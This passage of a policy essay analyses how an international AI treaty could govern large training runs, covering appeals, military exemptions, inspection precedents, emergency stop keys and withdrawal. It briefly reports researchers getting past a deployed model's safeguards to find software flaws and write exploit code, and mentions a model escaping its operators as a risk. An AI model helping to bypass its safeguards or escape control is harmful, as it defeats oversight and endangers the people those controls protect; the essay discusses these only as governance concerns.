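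The panel could also make B pay for the idle chips. That would deter pretexts more strongly, but it would also frighten honest members, especially small ones.

### Secret evidence

Publishing B's reasons might be as dangerous as publishing the company's own test results, or might reveal how B's intelligence services learned of a flaw. The agency could publish a summary and give the full reasons to a few security-cleared judges in a closed hearing. In some such cases, British courts use special advocates, who are cleared lawyers that see the secret evidence and argue for the person excluded from the hearing, but generally cannot discuss the evidence with that person after seeing it.

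A special advocate might struggle to challenge a technical claim without help from the company's engineers, so the panel would need cleared experts. Unless the treaty had a national-security exception, a member that would not show its evidence even in a closed hearing should lose any ground for refusal that depended on it. This could let a dangerous run through if B had real intelligence and preferred to protect its source. But without this rule, B could refuse a run on grounds that nobody outside its government could check.

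### A ruling that comes too late

North Macedonia waited just over three years for its judgment against Greece, long enough for twelve consecutive 90-day training runs. General Electric's judgment came more than four years after its purchase of Honeywell had failed. Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization in October 2017, after four states had closed their airspace to its aircraft. The Council's authority to hear the case was not settled until July 2020, and the states lifted their restrictions in January 2021, before the Council had ruled on the merits.

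Courts can work much faster when they plan for it. The Court of Arbitration for Sport sends judges to the Olympic Games, where they normally decide within 24 hours of an application. Deciding whether an athlete may compete is usually simpler than assessing B's evidence, but the AI agency could prepare in a similar way. Its judges could have technical advisers who read each file during the original review, and the panel could accept only evidence that was already in the file or in the records of B's regulator. Thirty days would still be tight for a serious dispute about loss of control.

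### When a member disables the court

The WTO's Appellate Body had seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal. WTO members appointed them by consensus, so any one country could block an appointment. The United States complained that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one judge was left.

A government that lost before a first-stage panel could then block the ruling by appealing to a body that was unable to hear the case. In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada and others agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States did not join.

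An AI treaty could avoid several of these weaknesses. Judges could stay in office until their successors took office, and an outside official could fill any seat left empty for 60 days. A first-stage ruling could take effect while an appeal was pending, so B would gain nothing by disabling the appeal body. This would be less risky if the ruling only sent the application back to the agency, because no run could then start on a single panel's decision alone.

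The American complaints are also a reason to keep the judges' task narrow, since governments are less likely to attack a court that decides only whether a refusal followed the rules. Still, better appointment rules will not make A or B obey the panel if either is determined not to. A could start the run without the agency's consent, and B could tell its officials to ignore a remand.

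## Training runs by governments

Suppose A's defence ministry, rather than a company, plans the example run. A's regulator would then have to review its own government's project and could hardly refuse if the head of government wanted the model. The law would still require two approvals, but only the international agency would be likely to say no.

In the earlier example, each authority misses 10% of dangerous runs, so 1% get past both if they err independently. If A's regulator approves everything its government proposes, 10% of that government's dangerous runs get through. If the treaty also exempts military projects from the agency's review, all of its dangerous military runs get through.

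A's regulator could still hold the ministry to standards for staff and security without being able to stop the run. Australia set up a separate safety regulator with a similar role in 2025 for its planned nuclear-powered submarines, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). It oversees how safely the navy handles reactors, but the government decides whether to have the submarines.

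### Why companies might want a government sponsor

If the treaty exempted military runs, the company behind the example run could offer its model to A's defence ministry. The ministry would sign a contract and declare the project secret. The chips, engineers and training plan could stay the same, but the run would no longer need the agency's approval. If the agency's review would have left the chips idle for 45 days, the company would save about $690 million.

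The sponsoring ministry might restrict foreign sales, insist on security clearances or claim rights over the model, so a company with many customers abroad might prefer the agency's review. The exemption would appeal most to companies that expected the agency to refuse them. Suppose that 18 of the 180 safe runs and 10 of the 20 dangerous runs in the earlier example found a sponsor. About 36% of the sponsored runs would then be dangerous, compared with 10% of all runs.

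### Exemptions that depend on use

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, does not apply to state aircraft, which Article 3 defines as aircraft used in military, customs and police services. A passenger jet that belongs to a government-owned airline is therefore still a civil aircraft.

The exemption for state aircraft is limited. These aircraft need permission to fly over or land in another country, and governments must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for state aircraft. A model trained by one country's ministry could harm people in another without needing that country's permission to enter, which makes a similar exemption for AI harder to defend.

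Classifying aircraft by use has also caused disputes. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* describes a complaint from the international pilots' federation that countries applied the distinction between civil and state aircraft inconsistently. The federation worried about crews who flew state aircraft on flights that were in effect civil transport. The AI equivalent would be a model that the company sells to both the ministry and the public.

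The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about mixed uses. Article 2, as amended in 2026, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company is involved. According to Recital 24, the Act covers systems with both a military and a civilian purpose, and military systems later used for civilian work.

That is a reasonable rule for a law about products, but it would come too late for a law about training. The company could train its model under a purely military contract and decide a month later to sell it. The regulator could then review the sale, but the run would be over. (Article 2 also leaves out most research and development before a product reaches the market, so it would not be much of a guide to licensing a run in any case.)

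Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the Act's national security exclusion conflicts with a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court. The court held that the national security exception to EU law covers only what governments do without involving private companies. The article also suggests that few companies are likely to use the exclusion, because building a separate system just for security agencies may not be profitable. That seems less likely to hold for frontier models, because a company can train one general model and adapt it for each customer without a second training run.

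An AI treaty could adopt the court's distinction and exempt only runs that government staff carry out on government computers. A government contract alone would then not exempt a run from the agency's approval, although a determined government could still qualify for the exemption by hiring the engineers and buying the data centre.

### Nuclear inspections and naval reactors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, which exempts the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. According to the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this during the negotiations in 1967 because they feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

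The United States responded by offering to open its civil plants voluntarily, and its agreement with the IAEA took effect in December 1980. The other four later made their own offers. Each government can exclude facilities that matter to its national security, and the IAEA chooses which of the rest to inspect. Britain and the United States must also report transfers of nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons, as the IAEA (2023) noted in a statement on Australia's submarines.

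The exemption made some sense in a treaty meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. A similar exemption would defeat the purpose of dual-key approval, since A and B are the countries most likely to attempt the largest training runs.

Countries without nuclear weapons have an exemption too. Under paragraph 14 of the standard inspection agreement, they can take nuclear material out of inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor. The government must first make an arrangement with the IAEA. The IAEA has to agree to matters such as timing and reporting, but it does not approve the military activity or learn its secrets. According to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023), the IAEA's director general originally proposed requiring the agency's board to approve such uses, but the final paragraph does not mention the board.

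Australia wants to be among the first countries to use the paragraph. Under AUKUS, its 2021 security pact with Britain and the United States, it plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines. It was still in talks with the IAEA in June 2026. The three governments say that the IAEA will be able to confirm that nobody has diverted nuclear material or misused declared facilities, and that Australia has no undeclared nuclear activities. In September, a British diplomat told the IAEA's board that it would receive the finished arrangement for "appropriate action", according to the transcript in FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). It is unclear from that phrase whether the board could reject the arrangement.

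As of November, no country had concluded an arrangement of this kind, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. In September, South Korea formally asked to begin consultations, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). It held its first technical meeting with the IAEA on 8 October. Brazil is also in talks. Submarine programmes can wait this long, since South Korea does not expect to launch its first boat until the mid-2030s, but a ministry planning a 90-day training run could not.

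China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the IAEA board's agenda, a move the three partners call politically motivated. One objection that the IAEA circulated in 2025 is that it is unprecedented to transfer so much weapons-grade uranium outside inspection to a country without nuclear weapons. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026) makes the broader criticism that Australia, Brazil and South Korea will all exploit critical weaknesses in the treaty and its inspection system. Rauf (2023) wrote that no navy using highly enriched uranium would let inspectors within 10 km of its fleet.

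The AUKUS governments have the stronger legal argument, because the paragraph's drafters had naval reactors in mind. Rauf's concern is about detection, and nobody can answer it until an arrangement exists and inspectors have tried to apply it.

The exemption has one useful safeguard. The AUKUS agreement forbids Britain and the United States to transfer nuclear material or equipment to Australia until it has an arrangement with the IAEA, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would also withhold fuel from Seoul if the talks with the IAEA went badly. As with reprocessing, much of the pressure comes from the fuel supplier, and a ministry with its own chips would not face it.

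### Inspecting military sites for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no military exemption. Its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared stockpiles, which both countries had kept at military sites. Any member can also request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, and neither country may vote.

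The country under inspection cannot refuse the inspection, but it can protect its secrets through managed access, which limits what inspectors see. It can cover equipment, ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random, or have them test samples only for banned chemicals. It must let inspectors inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work at a site that a government wanted to hide. US law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The destruction of declared stockpiles in the United States and Russia is better evidence that major powers will admit inspectors to military sites, though both countries had already agreed to give up the weapons stored there.

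### Government projects in the United States and China

Both governments pay for a lot of AI, but they mostly rely on companies to train frontier models. Neither has publicly claimed to have trained one itself, although a secret project would not appear in the public record.

The clearest state-run effort in the United States is the Energy Department's. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to build the Genesis Mission, a platform that would use federal data and the national laboratories' computers to train scientific models. A month earlier, the department had announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If each chip sustained 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the machine could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 129 days. A government laboratory could therefore complete the example run, even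 if nobody there plans a general-purpose model of that size.

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, mainly to adapt AI to military work. The example run would cost about $1.4 billion in computing alone, at $2 an hour for each chip, so one of these contracts would cover at most about a seventh of that. Such a contract would not make a company's general model exempt under the "exclusively military" test.

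China has state laboratories that train models. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, a language model with up to 200 billion parameters, published in 2021. More often, the state invests in companies. In January 2025, state-backed investors set up a 60 billion yuan fund for the AI industry, and several city governments' investment companies bought stakes in the developer Zhipu that year. DeepSeek, by contrast, grew out of a private hedge fund.

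A government that invests in an AI company has a reason to favour it, but the investment does not make the company's training runs government projects. A treaty that exempted every company with public money would exempt much of the industry in both countries.

### Four ways to cover government runs

| Design | Could anyone outside A stop the ministry's run? | What A would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
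| No exemption, with managed access | Yes, the agency | The site, the size of the run and some test results |
| Notification without approval | No | The date, the size and perhaps the site |
| A ceiling on compute | Only if the run would exceed the ceiling | Enough to show that it stays below |
| A joint international project | Yes, the project's members | Training methods and results, to the other members |

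There is a strong argument for covering government training runs on the same terms as private ones, because national regulators are weakest when overseeing their own governments. Equal terms would also prevent companies from avoiding international approval by finding a government sponsor.

Managed access works quite well for questions about size. If the ministry's data centre has 20 halls, an unlicensed run needs ten of them, and inspectors may enter five at random, the chance that they miss all ten is about 1.6%. They would still need to recognise training when they saw it, and to arrive before the ministry could stop the run and hide the evidence.

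Chemical inspectors can test whether a sample contains a banned substance and learn little else. It is harder to limit what inspectors learn when they must judge whether an AI model is dangerous, because the agency would need to know what the ministry's model could do, which its government may want to keep secret. The ministry could run the agency's tests itself and report only whether the model passed, but the agency would then need some proof that the ministry had tested the right model. A major power's strongest objection is that a rival state would gain a veto over its military programme, which no existing inspection system for nuclear or chemical weapons provides.

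A requirement only to notify other governments would be much less demanding. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Notice of the example run could similarly keep B from assuming the worst about a huge new data centre. But it would give B no power to object, and A might still refuse because B's spies and hackers would learn where and when to look.

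A ceiling on compute would bind the ministry without anyone having to judge its plans, and it would leave B little room to refuse for selfish reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1974, when they agreed to limit their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither needed the other's permission for a test below that limit. But the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after long arguments over how to measure the explosions.

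*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a global ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4 had already used twenty times that many, and the example run would use a thousand times as many. A higher ceiling would be easier to accept now, but better algorithms would steadily increase what a military could do within it. The country with the most chips would lose the most from any ceiling, and it would have to trust that its rival had no hidden data centre.

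The same proposal would allow one exception to the ceiling, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most powerful systems, and it would work in a closed facility with an isolated network. Belfield proposes a narrower partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which would begin with a pilot project and leave agreements with adversaries until last.

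The best argument for a joint project is that its members would not race one another. A joint project would also spread the cost. Belfield estimates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which he thinks possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and about 5 gigawatts of power.

But a leading country would have to share its methods with the others and might lose control of the finished model. That is probably a bigger sacrifice than letting an agency inspect one run. The United States would give up less under Belfield's partnership, but that arrangement could give China a stronger reason to build a rival project.

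A joint project would also bring back the problem of a government reviewing itself. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, MAGIC would train the most powerful models and enforce the limits on everyone else. If the people who approved its training runs also depended on those runs succeeding, the developer would again be licensing itself. The project would need a separate body with the power to refuse runs, and that body's staff should not come from the project.

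A high ceiling on government runs, with notification below it, looks like the most attainable option for a first treaty because it would not require A and B to approve each other's military projects. The agency could keep its veto over every company run, including those under military contract. A ministry would need the agency's consent before releasing an exempt model to the public. Companies would gain less from government sponsorship under these rules, but a dangerous government run below the ceiling could still go ahead.

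## Emergency overrides and withdrawal

A government that accepts a second key will probably want a way to bypass it in an emergency and a way to leave the treaty. A start override lets a run begin with only one regulator's approval, and a stop override lets either regulator halt a run that both have approved. A mistaken start can produce a dangerous model, while a mistaken stop mostly wastes time and money.

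### Two keys to start and one to stop

The company behind the example run saves checkpoints, so it can stop training and later resume from the last one. At $2 per chip-hour, a week's stop costs about $108 million, far less than the harm from a model that escapes its operators while two authorities discuss what to do.

Suppose that a danger appears during the run and that each authority has a 90% chance of noticing it. Suppose also that in any week of a safe run, each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. If they err independently, the rule for stopping has these effects over 13 weeks:

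| Who can stop the run | Chance that a real danger leads to a stop | Chance of at least one mistaken stop |
|---|---|---|
| A's regulator alone | 90% | 12% |
| Either authority | 99% | 23% |
| Only both together | 81% | 0.1% |

Letting either authority stop the run catches the most dangers but also causes the most false alarms. If each mistaken stop lasts a week, these stops cost about $28 million on average, or 2% of the run's computing bill. The real cost could be much higher, because the estimate relies on an invented 1% figure that assumes everyone is honest.

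A country could use the international agency's stop key, which halts a training run, to slow down a rival country's company. If the country's allies at the agency halted the run every other week, the run would take about twice as long. To prevent this, the treaty could give the stop key to the agency's chief inspector instead of its board. Each stop order could lapse after seven days unless the company's national regulator or the appeal panel extended it, and a second order could require new evidence. If the chips need licences that expire, the agency should not be able to get round these limits by refusing to renew a licence.

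A national government could also abuse a stop key, for instance to punish a company that displeased it. The closest real case so far involved two finished models rather than a training run.

### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came in a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had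 sent the letter.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it.

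On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in the words of a letter from the commerce secretary quoted by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5's users regained access the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests.

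The June order may have been an honest precaution, and nobody has shown that it was retaliation. But retaliation was easy to suspect, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which counts somewhat against the idea that it had singled Anthropic out.

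Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the episode raised questions about the evidence and about how anyone could review the order. An expiry date would have helped only a little, since a 14-day limit would have ended the order on 26 June, four days before the government lifted it. An independent review in the first week could have helped more, because a few testers could have quickly checked the central question of whether weaker models could do the same thing.

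Stopping a model that people already use also creates safety risks. The order cut off partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair security flaws. The case for a single stop key is stronger during training, when a stop would not remove anything people rely on. But an order written for finished models could still disrupt training. If A barred foreign nationals from working on the example run, the company might lose the engineers who knew how to run it safely.

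### Fuel for Tarapur

The Atomic Energy Act lets the president override the regulator to allow a nuclear export, and President Carter did so twice to send nuclear fuel to India. Under section 126, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find that an export meets the legal criteria before it issues a licence. If it cannot, the president may authorise the export by finding that withholding it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger the country's security. The president must then explain the decision to Congress and wait 60 days of continuous session.

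The United States had supplied India's reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, and had fuelled them for years. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and a 1978 US law tightened the criteria for nuclear exports. After a grace period, buyers not recognised as nuclear-weapon states had to accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear facilities, which India refused to do. In April 1978, President Carter overruled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and authorised a shipment of more than eight tonnes of fuel, according to ThePrint.

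The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided two larger applications, for almost 20 tonnes each, in May 1980. The State Department argued that they fell within the grace period because India's agent had filed them before September 1979 and expected the first shipments before March 1980. The commission rejected this reading in its *Memorandum and Order* (1980) and decided by four votes to none that it could not issue the licences. An absent fifth commissioner would have voted the same way. The commission added that it was only applying the criteria, not recommending for or against the exports.

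The State Department had already told the commission that the president was prepared to overrule it. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, complained that this meant ignoring the commission's view of the law, whatever it was. He added that India had enough fuel to run the reactors until early 1983, so there was no immediate shortage.

Carter authorised the exports on 19 June. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980), he told Congress that refusing could let India claim the United States had broken their agreement. India might then consider itself free to reprocess the fuel it already had. Gilinsky put that stock at 200 tons, from which India could separate more than a ton of plutonium. Carter also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

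Congress could block the exports only if both houses voted to. The House did so on 18 September, by 298 votes to 98. Six days later the Senate rejected the same resolution by 48 votes to 46, after Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The shipments therefore went ahead, although 344 of the 490 members who voted across the two houses, or 70%, had opposed them.

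Blocking such an override would be even harder today. *Statutory Legislative Procedures* advises reading this part of the Act in light of *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions by resolutions that bypass the president. Congress would probably have to pass a law and, if the president vetoed it, pass it again with a two-thirds majority in each house, which the Senate was far from reaching in 1980.

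Carter's reasons were respectable, and India had threatened to treat any halt in supply as the end of its obligations. But the override took 97 days from his order to the Senate's vote, longer than the example run, and was a foreign-policy decision described as an emergency. It also overrode only an American regulator. If A's head of government had the same power over A's regulator, the agency could still refuse the run, but its key would provide very little protection if that power extended to the agency too.

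The case for any emergency override to start a training run is weak, because a model cannot help with an emergency until someone has trained it. If the run takes 90 days, an urgent ten-day review makes the wait about 11% longer. But a company could update an existing model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in under two days, and if the update repaired a flaw that attackers were already using, a ten-day review would do real harm. Approving a limited amount of such training in advance would be better than letting one government declare an emergency.

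### Who decides that there is an emergency

Treaties often include a security exception, a clause that lifts a government's duties under the treaty when its security is at stake. The best known is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in time of war or another "emergency in international relations".

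For decades nobody knew whether a WTO panel could review a government's use of the national security exception. The first ruling came in April 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail traffic to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia claimed sole discretion over its own security, and the United States, a third party in the case, agreed that the panel could not judge the matter.

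The panel disagreed, as the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* explains. It treated the existence of an emergency as a question of fact and decided it for itself. Russia could define its own essential interests, provided it did so in good faith and stated them clearly enough. The panel then asked only whether it was implausible that the measures protected those interests. Russia met this test, since by then the UN had recognised the situation as an armed conflict. Ukraine therefore lost the case, even though the panel had agreed that it could review Russia's measures.

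In December 2022, later panels ruled that American tariffs on steel and aluminium failed the test because a worldwide surplus of metal was not an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no judges left, and the rulings never took effect.

An AI treaty that copied Article XXI would let A easily start the example run without the agency's approval. The 2019 panel's definition of an emergency included "heightened tension or crisis", and two countries racing to build the most powerful AI could plausibly claim that in most years. The review would also come too late. Ukraine waited about two and a half years for its ruling, and ten such runs could be completed in that time.

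A narrower exception could apply to one named run, limit its operations, and lapse after 30 days. The government invoking it would have to show its evidence to the appeal panel's cleared judges before training began. Some governments would refuse to sign the treaty without a broader exception, but a broad one would allow the runs the treaty is meant to check.

Who can renew an emergency power matters more than when it expires. In the United States, a national emergency ends if Congress passes a law to end it or the president proclaims its end, as *National emergencies* sets out. It also lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents renewed the emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, every year for more than four decades. If a country could extend its own emergency exception every 30 days, the international agency would have no real check on the training run.

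### Leaving with three months' notice

If the treaty offers no convenient exception, a state can withdraw. Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe those events, but nobody has the power to reject its reasons.

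North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It first gave notice on 12 March 1993, during a dispute over IAEA inspections, and suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one more day of notice was required. Many governments rejected this reasoning, and the treaty's members have never formally settled North Korea's status. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

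Three months is little warning that a country is building a bomb, but building one usually involves other stages at which someone may notice and object. The example training run takes only three months from start to finish. If A gave notice on 1 January and secretly began the run that day, it would finish on about 1 April, just as it became free to leave. If A waited until it was free to leave before starting, it could lawfully finish at the end of June.

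With a one-year notice period, A would still be bound for nine months after finishing a run it started on the first day. Other members would have more time to negotiate and could still demand inspections. But A could also use the year to buy more chips, and doubling its chips would cut the run to 45 days. The notice period should therefore reflect how long it takes to build a large data centre as well as how long training takes.

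The treaty should also state that the notice period restarts in full after a suspension, which would have removed North Korea's excuse. A determined state could still ignore the deadline, but the breach would be easier to prove, which would help other governments agree on a response.

### A company that went round the treaty

A state that never joins a treaty doesn't have to give notice of withdrawal. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, which created the International Seabed Authority, though Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) notes that the country has treated the convention as a statement of customary law. Under its own Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, the United States claims that its citizens may mine the international seabed as a freedom of the high seas.

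The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, already held exploration contracts from the Authority through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored, but the Authority still had no rules for commercial mining. In early 2025 the company turned to the United States, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). That April President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed permits, and within days the company's American subsidiary applied for one.

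TMC's first application to mine the Pacific seafloor commercially covered about 25,000 square kilometres. The version it filed in 2026 covers about 65,000, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. In April 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) found that this version met the legal requirements. In May NOAA certified another application, to explore some 122,000 square kilometres, but certification only lets the environmental review begin.

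Two conservation groups sued on 30 September. They allege that NOAA certified an application without releasing the documents the public needed to assess it, as the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) explains. On 9 November the company still had no American licence, but said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). (The exploration leases that the government awarded that month are in American federal waters, as Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports, so the Authority has no say over them.)

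The company behind the example run could likewise look for a home state outside the treaty. It would have a better excuse if the agency still had no working rules, as was the case with the International Seabed Authority. Finishing the rules sooner might not have stopped The Metals Company from leaving, though, since the US government wanted the minerals and was offering its own permit.

Treaty members could respond by refusing to buy the metal or to use a model trained without both keys. This would hurt a company that needed foreign customers, but it would have little effect on a government that wanted the model for its own intelligence services.

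### Duties that survive and chips that don't arrive

Some duties can continue after a treaty ends or a state leaves it. American nuclear agreements require the buyer to keep supplied material under inspection for as long as it has the material, even if the agreement ends. In 2009 the UN Security Council affirmed that a state which leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member.

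An AI treaty could keep its controls on chips in force after a state withdraws. If state A had bought its 320,000 chips under the treaty, they would stay under inspection after it left, and any run above 10²⁷ operations on them would still need the agency's consent. The same could apply to models that A had trained with the agency's approval. These duties would give A less to gain from leaving, but inspections would still depend on A letting the inspectors in. India regarded its promises about fuel already supplied to its Tarapur nuclear plant as conditional on new supplies, which suggests that cutting off supplies to punish a departing state may also end that state's cooperation over what it already has.

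The threat of cutting off a state's chip supply works best before the state has built up a stock. In an essay for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that countries could use export controls and sanctions against anyone who tried to build superintelligence outside an agreement. He points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and that most of the leading designs come from Nvidia.

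The chip supply chain is narrow, but cutting off new chips would not stop a training run on chips a country already had, just as India's fuel would have lasted for more than two years after a refusal. A cut-off would also be hard to use against the United States, because Nvidia is based there and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. The threat of a cut-off could seriously deter a country that had to import its chips, especially if the treaty made the cut-off automatic on the day the country gave notice. The suppliers would then not have to agree on a punishment while the country was training.

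The treaty could have an expiry date, which might persuade hesitant governments to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. An AI treaty might start with five years, since nobody knows whether 10²⁷ operations will still be a sensible threshold after that. But companies could prepare large runs for the day it lapsed, and if renewal needed everyone's consent, one hostile member could block it. A safer treaty would continue unless a majority of members voted to end it, and would require a review of the threshold every two years.
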